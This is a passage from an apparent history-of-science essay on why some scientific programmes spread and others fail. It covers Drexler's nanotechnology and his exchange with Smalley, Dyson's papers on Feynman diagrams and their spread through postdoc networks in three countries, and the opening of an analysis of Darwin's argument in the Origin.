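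Granqvist and Laurila (2011), in *Rage against Self-replicating Machines*, traced the American nanotechnology field from 1986 to 2005 through interviews, newsletters, congressional hearings and 327 news stories. They found that Drexler's meaning of "nanotechnology" dominated press coverage for most of the 1990s, often in reviews of science fiction. Most scientists who had heard of his ideas thought the ideas had no scientific basis, but a growing number found the word useful because it sounded like the next step after microtechnology and was vague enough to cover many kinds of research.

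In 1987 Britain's National Physical Laboratory offered funding for nanotechnology, which it defined as making and measuring things between 0.1 and 100 nanometres (billionths of a metre) in size. Under that definition, chemists could work on nanotechnology without believing in assemblers.

American physicists and chemists also needed money, because funding for the physical sciences stagnated in the late 1990s while biomedical research budgets grew quickly. A lobbyist told Granqvist and Laurila that nanotechnology was a way to get Congress excited about physical science and engineering. In January 2000 President Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative, a multibillion-dollar programme that also defined its subject by size. The New Atlantis (2004), which sided with Drexler, argued that politicians believed they were investing in his version of nanotechnology.

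Drexler's allies had expected this. Christine Peterson, who had founded the Foresight Institute with him to promote his ideas, complained in 1998 that people looking for funding had started using the term. She expected her side would have to keep adopting new terms.

Like Schrödinger's "other laws of physics", "nanotechnology" had become a term that each side could interpret in its own way. It helped bring physicists, chemists and engineers into one field, but an author who attracts people with an ambiguous term cannot control which meaning prevails. The scientists had more authority than Drexler, and the government adopted their meaning.

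### Drexler and Smalley's exchange

Richard Smalley, a chemist at Rice University who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize for discovering football-shaped carbon molecules, was the leading advocate of the scientists' version. In 2001 he had argued in *Scientific American* that an assembler would need many fingers to control the atoms in a reaction, but that the fingers would be too fat to fit into the space and the atoms would stick to them.

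Drexler replied in an open letter, which *Chemical & Engineering News* printed in December 2003 with three further letters and an introduction by Rudy Baum (Baum, *Nanotechnology*, 2003). Drexler wrote that he had never proposed such fingers. His machines would bring whole molecules together in the right position, and the atoms would stay bonded to their neighbours. Enzymes and ribosomes, the molecular machines of living cells, do not need fingers either.

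Smalley accepted that something like an enzyme could do precise chemistry, but replied that enzymes work only in water. Living things cannot make steel, silicon crystals or most of the other key materials of modern technology. Smalley wanted to know whether Drexler knew of an equally precise chemistry that worked without water.

Drexler answered that his factories would contain no enzymes. Computers would control the machinery, and conveyors would carry molecular parts to devices that held them in position. This would prevent most unwanted reactions by keeping the wrong molecules apart. Chemical groups next to the reaction could take the place of a solvent. He claimed that with suitable molecules each device could carry out millions of reactions per second with very few errors. He referred Smalley to his technical book, *Nanosystems* (1992), for the calculations.

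Smalley was not convinced. He wrote that pushing two molecules together will cause a reaction, but usually the wrong one, because many atoms have to move along a particular path at once. He thought that only something very like an enzyme could guide them, and that probably very few reactions would work reliably in Drexler's way. He ended by accusing Drexler and the people around him of having "scared our children". He had recently read 30 essays by Houston schoolchildren, and nearly half assumed that self-replicating nanobots were possible.

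The letters did not settle whether assemblers could be built. Smalley's point about water was a good objection to assemblers that use enzymes, but Drexler had not proposed using them. Drexler relied on calculations and computer models and had no working device. The Foresight Institute treated Smalley's remark about enzymes as a concession, and The New Atlantis wrote that nobody had sustained a scientific case against Drexler's ideas. Even if that was true, it did not mean that anyone could build an assembler. *Bounding an emerging technology* (Kaplan and Radin, 2011) argues that the magazine that published the letters helped to reduce a complicated set of uncertainties to two opposing positions.

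The exchange also shows that Drexler's central image, the factory, worked badly on a chemist. When Smalley asked about solvents and reaction paths, Drexler began his answer with factories, and Smalley complained that Drexler had gone back to his "mechanical world". The image helped engineers think about molecules but gave chemists little reason to think like engineers, whereas Wright's landscape had helped each of its two audiences think in the other's terms.

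### What the failures add

Neither an author's prestige nor a new source of money guarantees that readers will adopt the author's programme. Wilson had prestige, and money flowed into nanotechnology, but readers did not adopt the programme in either case. Someone who studied only successful books, such as Dobzhansky's and Schrödinger's, might credit prestige or money for their success because they would not see the books that had the same advantages and failed.

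Wilson needed social scientists and Drexler needed chemists, and both may also have failed partly because they seemed to tell those readers that another discipline already had the main answer. Dobzhansky needed naturalists, and his book gave them new questions about the wild populations they already studied. Two failures are too few to establish a rule, and Drexler might have lost to a better-funded rival anyway.

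*Engines of Creation* also shows that a book can draw readers into a field without convincing them of the author's programme. Smalley, who became the best-known opponent of Drexler's programme, told him that reading the book in 1991 had led him into nanotechnology.

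## What Dyson's papers added to Feynman's diagrams

Freeman Dyson wrote his two 1949 papers for a much narrower audience than Wilson's or Drexler's. His readers already thought quantum electrodynamics was worth studying, but they needed a way to calculate results from it.

### Infinite answers and too many terms

In quantum electrodynamics, electrons repel each other by exchanging virtual photons, particles of light that exist only briefly. Werner Heisenberg and Wolfgang Pauli wrote down the basic equations in the late 1920s, and they worked well as a first approximation. Physicists expected the second approximation to add small corrections. *Probing the Consistency of Quantum Field Theory I* (Blum, 2026) describes how Oppenheimer in 1930 calculated the correction to the light that hydrogen emits and found that it was infinite. A virtual photon can have any amount of energy if it exists briefly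 enough, and the sum over all those amounts had no limit.

For most purposes physicists could stop at the first approximation and ignore the problem. Then in 1947 Willis Lamb, who had worked on microwave radar during the war, measured a gap between two energy levels of hydrogen and found that it was about 1 gigahertz smaller than expected. The correction was finite and nonzero, so physicists needed a theory that could calculate it.

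Physicists also had trouble keeping track of the terms. Two electrons can exchange any number of photons, and the full answer includes every possibility. The historian of science David Kaiser explains in *Physics and Feynman's Diagrams* (2005) how physicists sorted the possibilities by size. Each exchanged photon contributes a factor of e², where e is the electron's charge. In suitable units, e² is the fine-structure constant, about 1/137.

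- One photon gives e², or about 0.007.
- Two photons give e⁴, or about 0.00005.
- Three photons give e⁶, or about 0.0000004.

A physicist can therefore stop after a few terms, if each one is finite. But even the e⁴ terms were very hard to work out. One of Heisenberg's students tried such a calculation in the mid-1930s and ended up with hundreds of terms, some of them four or five lines long. It was easy to confuse two terms or leave one out.

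### One diagram, factor by factor

Feynman drew his diagrams with space running across the page and time running up it. In the diagram for the simplest encounter between two electrons, one electron's line runs from point 1 at the bottom left up to point 5 and on to point 3 at the top left. The other electron's line runs from point 2 at the bottom right up to point 6 and on to point 4 at the top right. A wavy line for the photon joins points 5 and 6, which are called vertices.

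The electron on the right emits the photon at 6 and recoils, much as a hunter does after firing a rifle. The electron on the left absorbs the photon at 5 and changes course. In slightly simplified notation, the factors for the parts of the drawing are:

| Part of the diagram | Factor | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Line from 1 to 5 | K(5,1) | The left electron travels freely to 5 |
| Line from 2 to 6 | K(6,2) | The right electron travels freely to 6 |
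| Vertex 6 | eγ | The right electron emits a photon |
| Wavy line | δ(5,6) | The photon travels between 6 and 5 |
| Vertex 5 | eγ | The left electron absorbs the photon |
| Line from 5 to 3 | K(3,5) | The left electron travels on to 3 |
| Line from 6 to 4 | K(4,6) | The right electron travels on to 4 |

The factors K and δ are amplitudes, quantities that physicists multiply and add before squaring the result to get a probability. The symbol γ stands for arrays of numbers that keep track of the electron's spin. The exchange could happen anywhere and at any time, so the physicist multiplies the factors and adds up the results for all possible positions of 5 and 6. Apart from a constant, this gives

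e² ∬ [K(3,5) γ K(5,1)] [K(4,6) γ K(6,2)] δ(5,6) d5 d6

Each square bracket describes one electron, and δ connects them. The two vertices contribute the factor e². Squaring the result gives a fairly good estimate of the probability that the electrons will scatter in this way.

If the electrons exchange two photons, there are four vertices and the factor is e⁴. Feynman found nine diagrams for this case, and each translates into an integral by the same method. Wüthrich (2013) points out in *Feynman's Struggle and Dyson's Surprise* that a single diagram often covers several cases that physicists had previously treated separately. The integral above, for example, includes photons travelling in either direction between the electrons.

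The diagrams did not remove the infinities. Most of the nine integrals were infinite, and Feynman had to alter them one at a time after writing them down.

### Why the Pocono talk failed

Feynman presented his diagrams in the spring of 1948 at a private meeting of 28 theorists at the Pocono Manor Inn in Pennsylvania. Schwinger had just spent most of the day explaining his own way of removing the infinities, so Feynman started late and had to rush.

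According to Schweber's *Feynman and the visualization of space-time processes* (1986), Feynman had also changed the plan for his talk. Hans Bethe, his senior colleague at Cornell, had noticed that the audience interrupted Schwinger whenever he discussed the physics but not while he did mathematics, so he advised Feynman to be mathematical too. Feynman had meant to start from physical ideas, but he began with his own notation, which nobody there knew, and a general formula that he could not yet fully derive.

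Paul Dirac kept asking "Is it unitary?", meaning, roughly, do the probabilities of all possible outcomes add up to one? Feynman replied that he didn't know, because he treated positrons, the antiparticles of electrons, as electrons going backwards in time. Edward Teller asked whether three electrons in a helium atom could briefly share a state that has room for only two. Feynman said yes, and later recalled the result as "chaos". Niels Bohr objected that quantum mechanics does not allow particles to have definite paths, but apologised after his son Aage told him he had misunderstood Feynman.

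Other listeners asked what rules governed the diagrams, but Feynman had no general rules to give. When they asked him to justify a step, he offered to work through an example and show that the answer was right, but they thought that would take too long.

Feynman's place in the programme was only part of the problem. He also lacked a derivation and a clear explanation, and he had left out the effects of photons that briefly turn into an electron and a positron. Wüthrich thinks the main obstacle was the outdated theory behind the diagrams. Feynman worked with wave functions for individual particles, while most experts had moved on to quantum field theory, which treats particles as units of energy in a field.

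Feynman's rival Schwinger was more receptive. They compared results in the hallway, and their terms matched even though neither understood the other's method.

### What Dyson supplied

Dyson studied mathematics at Cambridge before coming to Cornell in 1947 to work with Bethe. At first he found Feynman's diagrams "completely baffling", according to *Dyson on Feynman and Schwinger*, an extract from Kaiser's book about the diagrams. But in the summer of 1948 he drove from Cleveland to Albuquerque with Feynman and then attended Schwinger's lectures in Michigan. No one else had talked at such length with both men about their methods. On a long bus journey back east, he worked out how to prove that Feynman's and Schwinger's theories were equivalent. He told his parents that the proof was "neither difficult nor particularly clever", but undeniably important if nobody had got there first.

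When Dyson wrote *The Radiation Theories of Tomonaga, Schwinger, and Feynman* (1949), Feynman had published nothing about the diagrams, and Schwinger had published only a two-page letter about his method. Dyson therefore had to introduce both approaches almost from scratch. He also covered Tomonaga's, which closely resembled Schwinger's.

Dyson showed that the factor Feynman assigned to each line matched a quantity in quantum field theory, which roughly describes what happens when a field creates a particle at one point in empty space and removes it at another. Physicists could now derive the diagrams from a theory they already accepted, without sharing Feynman's view, described in American Scientist's *Richard Feynman's Diagrams*, that the lines showed what particles really did. Dyson also gave step-by-step rules for drawing the diagrams and translating them into mathematical expressions,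 which Feynman's listeners at Pocono had wanted.

The second paper dealt with the infinities. Feynman, Schwinger and Tomonaga had removed them only from the first round of corrections, and only in a few problems. They relied on a procedure called renormalisation. An electron's measured mass is

m = m₀ + δm

where m₀ is the mass it would have without its own electromagnetic field and δm is the contribution of that field. The theory gives an infinite value for δm, but nobody can measure m₀ or δm separately. Wherever their sum appears in a calculation, a physicist can put in the measured mass instead. The charge gets similar treatment. For this to work in general, the infinities in every diagram, however complicated, have to combine into a mass or a charge.

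Dyson proved this by sorting the diagrams by shape. He traced the infinities to insertions on a line, as when an electron emits a photon and reabsorbs it, and insertions at a vertex, as when an extra photon bridges the point where an electron meets another photon. Removing all these insertions leaves a simpler diagram, which Dyson called irreducible. He then accounted for the missing pieces by changing the factors for the remaining lines and vertices, and found that the infinite parts appeared only in combinations that he could interpret as the electron's mass and charge. Because the argument depended on the shapes of the diagrams, it also applied to those that nobody had calculated.

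Dyson's proof had a gap where infinite pieces overlapped, which Abdus Salam closed a few years later. Dyson had also left open whether the whole series has a finite sum. In *Divergence of Perturbation Theory in Quantum Electrodynamics* (1952), he argued tentatively that it does not, but added that this made no difference to the accuracy of practical calculations.

### How much of this was explanation

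Dyson's instructions for using the diagrams and his introductions to the rival methods were exposition, since Feynman was already calculating with the diagrams. His derivation of the diagrams from field theory and his proof that the methods were equivalent were new mathematics, although they mainly connected other people's inventions. His treatment of infinities at every order did more than connect existing work. Feynman had believed that renormalisation would always work, but "I never proved it", he later told Schweber.

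Dyson wrote in *The S Matrix in Quantum Electrodynamics* that he had used "no new ideas or techniques" and was surprised by how easily the infinities disappeared. Wüthrich gives part of the credit to Feynman's way of representing the problem, which picked out the elements that Dyson needed to change. Because a good notation led to a new result, the explanation and the discovery are hard to separate completely.

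Feynman gave Dyson's first paper to a graduate student and asked whether he should read it, and the student said no. Dyson cheerfully told his parents about this in a letter, saying that Feynman was the one person in the world with nothing to learn from the paper.

Other physicists had more to learn, and for several months Dyson's papers were their only published source. The papers appeared in February and June 1949. Feynman's own diagrams were first printed in the *Physical Review* of 15 September, according to the bookseller Ptak (2014). Feynman's 1949 papers gave rules but no complete proof, as he acknowledged the following year in *Mathematical Formulation of the Quantum Theory of Electromagnetic Interaction*. Kaiser reports that physicists cited Dyson's papers more often than Feynman's for years afterwards. The citations show that physicists valued Dyson's papers, but not whether they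 wanted the instructions or the proofs.

### Schwinger's objection

Schwinger avoided the diagrams. He later remarked that they had "brought computation to the masses" and called them at most a matter of "pedagogy, not physics". Dyson's proof that Feynman's and Schwinger's methods are equivalent partly supports him, because no experiment can favour the diagrams if both methods give the same answer to every problem.

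In 1949 Robert Karplus and Norman Kroll, two young theorists at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, used the diagrams to calculate the e⁴ corrections to the electron's magnetic moment, which measures how strongly a spinning electron responds to a magnetic field. They found a value of 1.001147, compared with exactly 1 without corrections, which agreed very well with the latest measurements. According to Times Higher Education's *Bringing QFT to the masses*, probably not even Schwinger could have extended his own method to higher orders.

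Eight years later other physicists found a series of algebraic errors in Karplus and Kroll's work. Fixing them changed the answer only from the fifth decimal place, but that was where Karplus and Kroll's new corrections mattered, since e⁴ is about 0.00005. They had used the diagrams to identify which integrals to calculate, but they could still make mistakes in the algebra, and their result had agreed with experiment despite those mistakes.

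The diagrams also saved much time. At a meeting in January 1949, Murray Slotnick presented a calculation of how neutrons interact with electrons. Oppenheimer told him it must be wrong because it contradicted a new theorem by Kenneth Case, a researcher at the Institute. Feynman, who had never worked on the problem, calculated part of it in a more general form in a few hours that evening. His answer agreed with Slotnick's, which had taken more than six months, and he later found the error in Case's proof. Feynman said long afterwards that he had only made calculation more efficient, but that a large enough gain was "practically a discovery".

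As Schwinger said, the diagrams added no new law of nature, but they changed which calculations physicists could realistically attempt. It is hard to say how much of that change came from Dyson's papers. Karplus and Kroll, for example, learned the method from Dyson in person and thanked him in print for "much helpful discussion".

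## How the diagrams spread from person to person

Karplus and Kroll could learn the diagrams from Dyson because all three were at the Institute for Advanced Study in the autumn of 1948. Oppenheimer had become director the year before, on condition that he could bring in more young physicists on temporary posts. Many at the Institute objected, but he raised the number of postdocs in theoretical physics by 60% in a year. He called the place his "intellectual hotel", and the postdocs usually stayed for two years.

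The offices for the new visitors were not finished, so Dyson and 11 other young theorists spent much of the autumn at desks in a single room. It was Oppenheimer's own office, which was free because he was in Europe (Kaiser, 2020). Dyson, who never earned a doctorate, taught the others to use the diagrams and organised group calculations with them.

Oppenheimer disliked the diagrams at first. He interrupted Dyson's seminars so often that the postdocs asked Dyson to repeat each one the next day, without telling Oppenheimer. After Bethe intervened on Dyson's behalf, Oppenheimer gave in with a note that read "nolo contendere" (no contest).

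The postdocs then left for teaching jobs and took the method with them, which Kaiser calls a postdoc cascade. His lecture slides, *Teaching Feynman's Tools* (Kaiser, 2020), list many of their posts. Kroll went to Columbia, Karplus to Harvard and Berkeley, and Fritz Rohrlich to Cornell, Princeton and Iowa. Murray Gell-Mann took the diagrams to Chicago, Francis Low to Urbana and Donald Yennie to Stanford. In dissertations from eight American universities, graduate students thanked the former postdocs who had taught them.

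### Who used the diagrams

Kaiser searched the *Physical Review*, the main American physics journal, page by page for Feynman diagrams, because some authors cited Feynman or Dyson without using the diagrams and others used them without citing either man. He found diagrams in more than 100 papers by 114 authors published between 1949 and 1954. In his lecture, he estimated the doubling time at two and a half to three years.

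American physics was also growing quickly, but not as quickly as the diagrams were spreading. Bettencourt, Cintrón-Arias and colleagues (2005), in *The power of a good idea*, put the doubling time for the number of physics graduate students at 6.24 years.

More than four-fifths of the papers came from the Institute's postdocs or people those postdocs later trained in their next jobs. All but two of the remaining authors had dealt directly with Feynman. When they first used the diagrams, 37% of the authors were graduate students and 45% were postdocs. Almost all the rest had finished their doctorates less than seven years earlier. The first English-language textbooks to teach the diagrams came out in 1955, too late for these authors to learn from them.

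These figures show that the users knew one another, but not that they needed personal contact to learn the diagrams. Theoretical physics was a small field, and a young theorist keen on quantum electrodynamics had good reason to seek out the Institute, so some of the 114 might have taken up the diagrams without that contact. Physicists who had the papers but no teacher provide a better test.

### Learning from print

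Many physicists outside the Princeton network struggled to use the diagrams. Rohrlich advised a graduate student at the University of Pennsylvania, where nobody from the network taught, to pick another dissertation topic or leave graduate school. According to Kaiser, whole departments that had no contact with the network's postdocs did not use the diagrams for years after Dyson published his instructions.

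Even experts had trouble using the diagrams. Robert Marshak of Rochester, who had heard Feynman's talk at Pocono, had to ask Feynman to do a diagram calculation for him in 1948. In the winter of 1950, a graduate student and two postdocs exchanged increasingly detailed letters because they had tried the same calculation and got three different answers. As late as 1953, Leonard Schiff of Stanford thought it worth mentioning in a letter of recommendation that his student understood the diagrams.

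Eugen Merzbacher (2006), reviewing Kaiser's book *Drawing Theories Apart*, remembers learning the diagrams differently. He had taken his doctorate at Harvard under Schwinger, who avoided them. He and colleagues at the University of North Carolina and Duke University then taught each other by working through Dyson's lecture notes. He considers this part of the informal spread that Kaiser describes. But he mentions no teacher who already knew the method, so written notes and motivated colleagues may have been enough.

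Bettencourt, Kaiser and their colleagues knew of only one case in which a few physicists had learned the diagrams well enough from articles or textbooks alone. Merzbacher's group may be close to a second case, although lecture notes probably left readers fewer steps to work out than Dyson's papers did.

### The United States, Japan and the Soviet Union

In *Spreading the tools of theory*, Kaiser, Ito and Hall compared how physicists in the United States, Japan and the Soviet Union learned the diagrams. They argue that theorists acquire skills much as experimenters do, and experimenters have long been known to depend on local practice.

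Japanese physicists had few contacts with Princeton, but they were already working on the same problem. Tomonaga's students met in the prefabricated hut where he lived after bombing destroyed his house. They had invented their own line drawings to keep track of virtual particles. Hideki Yukawa, a senior Japanese physicist visiting the Institute, sent them news of the diagrams and copies of Dyson's papers. After several months of study, they replaced their own notation with Feynman's.

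The method spread from Tokyo in much the same way as in the United States. In 1949 the American occupation authorities ordered a tenfold expansion of the university system, partly to weaken the old imperial universities. Tomonaga's students got jobs at Osaka and elsewhere and taught the diagrams there. Japanese particle theorists also had a new organisation, whose informal newsletter circulated unpublished work.

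Soviet physicists had to learn the diagrams from print alone, because the Cold War cut off personal contact with American physicists from about 1948 to 1954. No Soviet journal published a Feynman diagram until 1952, three years after the *Physical Review*. By the end of 1954, 12 Soviet papers had used the diagrams, compared with more than 100 American ones. Aleksei Galanin wrote six of the Soviet papers. He was working on the hydrogen bomb and needed to calculate corrections to the way electrons scatter light, so he spent a year studying Feynman's and Dyson's papers.

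Kaiser calls the Soviet case a "natural experiment", in which an accident of history kept one group of physicists away from an influence that others had. Galanin's success shows that a capable physicist could learn the rules from Dyson's text, given a year and a strong reason. But all 12 papers applied Dyson's rules to quantum electrodynamics like a recipe, while physicists in the other two countries were already adapting the diagrams to new problems.

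Other things besides a lack of contact held Soviet physicists back. Lev Landau, one of the most influential among them, disliked the diagrams and allowed no discussion of them in his seminar. He told an interested graduate student that it would be "immoral" to chase such "fashions". Even a Soviet physicist with a teacher from Princeton would have faced his opposition. Foreign journals also became harder to get, so the printed instructions may have reached fewer people too.

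Later events in the Soviet Union strengthen Kaiser's case. Soviet physicists started using the diagrams at a rate comparable to other countries' only after the "Atoms for Peace" programme allowed them and American physicists to meet again for long visits, from 1955. Japan complicates his case somewhat, because Tomonaga's group learned mostly from papers and letters. But they had already learned from their own drawings much of what an American student had to learn from a postdoc.

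### An epidemic model of an idea

Bettencourt and colleagues tried to measure the spread in all three countries with models of infectious disease. Their preferred model sorts physicists into four classes:

- **S**, susceptible: people who might take up the diagrams
- **E**, exposed: people who are learning them but have not used them in print
- **I**, infected: people who use them
- **Z**, sceptics: people who reject them, as Landau did

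New physicists enter S at a steady rate. When they meet a user, they either become users at once or start learning. Learners become users after a while, and sooner if they keep meeting users. Sceptics also compete for newcomers, though meeting a sceptic can make someone curious enough to start learning. A simpler version has a fifth class, R, for people who have "recovered" and no longer use the idea. This class matters little here because people rarely lose a useful technique.

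The main result is the reproductive number R₀, the number of new users that one typical user creates when nearly everyone else is still susceptible. If it is above 1, the idea spreads. In this model

R₀ = β(ε + pμ) / (μ(ε + μ))

where β is the number of susceptible people whom one user wins over per year, either to immediate use or to learning, and p is the share who start using the diagrams at once. Learners become users at a rate ε per year, even without further contact. People leave at a rate μ per year, so 1/μ is the average number of years for which they stay active.

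If nearly all learners go on to become users, the formula is roughly β/μ, or people won over per year multiplied by years of activity. The best fits were:

| Country | People won over per year (β) | Years of activity (1/μ) | R₀ |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.49 | 40 | 18.4 |
| Japan | 2.4 | 32 | 74.8 |
| Soviet Union | 1.8 | 13 | 18.8 |

An American user won over about one person every two years, which is slow for an epidemic. R₀ is high because in the model each user stays active for an average of 40 years. If that average were five years and nothing else changed, the American R₀ would fall to about 1.9.

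Bettencourt and colleagues conclude that the diagrams spread like a very slow disease from which people hardly ever recover. They attribute Japan's lead to how well its physicists had organised themselves. Japan also came first in the two simpler models they tried, so the ranking is fairly robust. The R₀ values depend heavily on the model, however, with Japan's at about 50 in one of the simpler models and 150 in the other.

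The estimated 40-year period of use is the weakest part, because the American and Japanese data cover only six years, from 1949 to 1954. The modellers had to choose a range for each quantity, and the lowest exit rate they allowed was 0.025 per year, which corresponds to 40 years of use. The exit rate in the American fit equals that limit. Three of the fit's other values are also almost at the edge of their ranges, including the rate at which new physicists arrive. Some prominent users stopped much sooner. Feynman was working almost entirely on superfluid helium by 1953, and in the same year Enrico Fermi persuaded Dyson to change fields.

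Bettencourt and colleagues could not tell from the data whether users would outnumber sceptics in the long run. Fits in which sceptics eventually outnumbered users matched the data about as well as those in which users did, so they allowed only the latter, in line with what actually happened. Using known history this way is reasonable, but it means the model cannot explain why the diagrams prevailed.

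The model also cannot settle whether physicists could learn from print, because it assumes that people in the susceptible class start learning only when they meet a user or a sceptic. A good fit therefore shows only that the growth is compatible with the assumed spread by contact. The Soviet figures illustrate the problem. They cover 1952 to 1959, combining years of isolation with years of renewed visits, yet they give almost the same R₀ as the American figures. Kaiser's tracing of who taught whom is much stronger evidence of spread by contact than the curves are.

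### How local schools changed the diagrams

Dyson had justified the diagrams for quantum electrodynamics, where each extra photon makes a term about 137 times smaller. Fewer than 20% of the papers Kaiser found used the diagrams for long calculations like Karplus and Kroll's. More than half were about nuclear particles, which new accelerators were producing in unexpected variety.

Applying the diagrams to nuclear particles was a strange choice, because the forces between these particles are strong. Physicists estimated that the coupling constant, which is about 1/137 in electrodynamics, was between 7 and 57 for these forces. If it is 15, the first term in the series has a factor of 15, the second 225 and the third 3,375, so the later terms, which a physicist would like to leave out, are the largest. In late 1951 Feynman himself told Fermi not to trust diagram calculations about mesons, one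 family of these particles. Another physicist compared the practice to the nineteenth-century fashion for measuring skulls.

People kept drawing the diagrams because they had found other uses for them. Theorists at Rochester, which had a new accelerator, used them to classify the particles that went into and came out of a collision. Other physicists used them to compare two processes they could not calculate. They counted the vertices in each diagram, and the process with more strong-force vertices and fewer electromagnetic ones was probably more common.

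Each department taught its students its own version of the diagrams. At Columbia, Kroll's students kept to Dyson's rules, but students at Rochester found them less useful. The drawings also began to differ, and Kaiser says he could look at a diagram from the *Physical Review* of the early 1950s and guess with reasonable accuracy where its author had trained. Postdocs often assigned homework in which students only had to draw the right diagrams, not translate them into mathematics. Those students learned to start with a drawing whether or not the rest of Dyson's method applied.

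The physicists who learned in person often departed furthest from Dyson's papers, while Galanin, who had only the papers, followed them closely. Physicists taught in person picked up the habit of using the diagrams more reliably than the reasons for trusting them. This may have been an advantage, since far fewer people would have used the diagrams in the 1950s if they had kept to cases where Dyson's proof held.

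Geoffrey Chew at Berkeley went furthest in separating the diagrams from quantum field theory, from which Dyson had derived them. By 1961 he had decided that the theory was "sterile" for nuclear forces, but he wanted to keep the diagrams. One of his examples showed two particles called pions attracting each other by exchanging a rho meson. Rotated by 90 degrees, the same diagram shows two pions colliding and forming a rho meson, which then breaks up into two pions. The rho meson could therefore be read as either the carrier of a force or a composite of two pions. Chew inferred that no nuclear particle was more elementary than the others, an idea he called "nuclear democracy".

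Each reading also gives an equation that contains the rho's mass and the strength of its interaction with pions. Chew and his students solved the two equations for both unknowns. Kaiser reports that they got a mass of 750 million electronvolts, compared with a measured 740, and a strength of 13, compared with a measured 11. Few people at the time could calculate anything comparable about nuclear particles. However, the larger programme did not replace field theory, and Merzbacher thinks Kaiser's book gives it far too much space.

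Kaiser suspects that the diagrams also lasted because they looked familiar. They resembled the space-time drawings students saw in relativity courses and the particle tracks in accelerator photographs. Some textbook authors told readers not to take the diagrams as pictures of real events, but drew them as if they were. Kaiser's explanation is plausible, but much harder to check than who taught whom.

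In 1973 David Gross, Frank Wilczek and David Politzer discovered that the strong nuclear force becomes weaker at very short distances. The discovery let physicists justify term-by-term calculations for processes at those distances, much as Dyson had for electrons and light. By then they had been drawing Feynman diagrams of nuclear forces for more than 20 years.

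## Darwin's long argument and the half of it that persuaded

Nobody had watched one species turn into another, so readers of Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* (1859) could not check his argument against an experiment, as a physicist could check a calculation made with a Feynman diagram. Darwin had to persuade them largely with facts that naturalists already knew, and much depended on how he arranged those facts.

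Darwin wrote the book in less than a year. He had drafted his theory in 1842 and again in 1844, and by June 1858 he had written more than a quarter of a million words of a much larger work. Then Wallace sent him a manuscript with nearly the same idea, and Darwin condensed his material into a single volume. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Darwin*, he left out the tables of data and the references to scientific literature that he had prepared for specialists.

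### From pigeons to nature

The first four chapters make the case for natural selection. Chapter I is about domestic animals and plants, and Chapter II is about variation in the wild. Chapter III extends Thomas Malthus's argument about human populations to all living things, which produce more offspring than can survive. In Chapter IV, Darwin combines these points to argue that if individuals differ, offspring inherit some of the differences, and many individuals die young, then useful differences will tend to accumulate.

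Chapters V to IX deal mainly with difficulties for the theory. Chapters X to XIII cover the order of fossils in the rocks, the places where species live, and the similarities between their bodies and embryos, all of which make sense if species share ancestors. Chapter XIV sums up the argument.

Darwin's main example in Chapter I is the pigeon. He wrote that an ornithologist who took the fancy breeds for wild birds would class at least twenty of them as separate species, yet Darwin believed they all came from the wild rock pigeon. Many breeders thought each breed had its own wild ancestor. Darwin answered that this would require at least seven or eight wild species with the breeds' peculiar features, and nobody had found them. He said the breeders saw small differences every day but did not add them up over many generations. He suggested that naturalists who laughed at the idea of one species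 descending from another might learn some caution from the breeders' mistake.

By the end of the passage, a reader has accepted that small inherited differences can add up to large ones, without having to believe anything new about wild animals. Darwin also described "unconscious selection", in which people change a breed by keeping their best animals, without planning to create a new one. This makes it easier to imagine selection happening in nature, where there is no breeder.

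In Chapter IV Darwin asked, "what may not nature effect?" Breeders choose features they can see, for their own benefit, but in the wild selection acts on any difference that affects survival, including differences in internal organs, and has far longer to work. A Victorian magazine article, reproduced by Dickens Journals Online, copied part of this comparison for general readers.

Darwin then raised the obvious objections himself and answered each one as he went. He asked how something as complicated as an eye could develop gradually, how sterile worker insects could evolve when they have no offspring to inherit their instincts, why crosses between species are so often sterile, and why so few fossils show one species changing into another. He kept adding replies as critics found new problems, and the sixth edition has an extra chapter of them.

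The comparison with breeding also caused trouble because breeders have intentions, and even some of Darwin's friends complained that he had made natural selection sound like a god. In 1860 Darwin told the geologist Charles Lyell that he should have called it "natural preservation".

### A true cause

Some of the readers Darwin most wanted to convince had firm views about what counts as a scientific explanation. One was the astronomer John Herschel, whose book on scientific method Darwin read as a student in 1831 and again in 1838, while working out natural selection. Herschel wanted scientists to explain things by a *vera causa* ("true cause"), a standard that goes back to Isaac Newton.

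Hodge (1977), in *The Structure and Strategy of Darwin's 'Long Argument'*, illustrates the standard with a dead rabbit in the garden. The neighbour's cat is a good explanation because we already know that the cat exists and that cats can kill rabbits. A burst of cosmic radiation that accompanies every sunrise is a poor explanation because there is no other evidence that such bursts exist. The neighbour's hamster is also a poor one because, although it exists, there is no reason to think it could kill a rabbit. Even with the cat, we still have to ask whether it killed this particular rabbit.

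Hodge argues that the *Origin* addresses three questions: whether natural selection exists, whether it could produce new species, and whether it did produce the species we know. Darwin gave a similar list in an 1863 letter to the botanist George Bentham. He wrote that belief in natural selection rested on its being a *vera causa* (true cause), on the analogy with breeding, and chiefly on the way it connected "a host of facts".

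Pence (2015), in *Charles Darwin and Sir John F. W. Herschel*, accepts that the argument has three parts but thinks Hodge makes the *vera causa* standard too demanding. For Herschel, the standard was only a minimum test that a hypothesis had to pass before it deserved further study. One of Herschel's examples was a slow change in the Earth's orbit that might have cooled the climate. He called it a real cause but said that whether it was large enough was "another consideration".

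| Chapters | Subject | What they show, according to Hodge | What they show, according to Pence |
|---|---|---|---|
| I–III | Breeding, wild variation, the struggle for existence | Natural selection exists | Natural selection is a true cause and worth studying |
| IV–VIII | Natural selection, laws of variation, complex organs, instinct, hybrids | It could produce species | It could produce species |
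| IX | Gaps in the fossil record | It probably did produce them | It could produce species |
| X–XIII | Fossil succession, geography, classification, embryos | It probably did produce them | It also explains facts beyond those it was proposed to explain |

On Pence's reading, someone could accept natural selection as a respectable hypothesis after three chapters and still be unconvinced at the end of the book. Herschel, whose standard Darwin was probably trying to meet, was apparently such a reader. Darwin heard indirectly that Herschel had called the theory "the law of higgledy-piggledy", and was stung. Herschel noted in his own copy of the *Origin* that Darwin admitted not knowing what caused small individual differences, yet claimed to have a "sufficient theory" of their results.

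Bradley (2022), in *Natural selection according to Darwin*, doubts that Darwin was trying to meet the *vera causa* standard. In early 1860 Darwin told his friend the botanist Joseph Hooker that he cared less than the zoologist Thomas Huxley did about showing that natural selection was a *vera causa*. The letter to Bentham makes it hard to believe that the standard meant nothing to Darwin, but both letters fit the view that he relied mainly on how many different facts his theory could explain.

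### Why selection comes before descent

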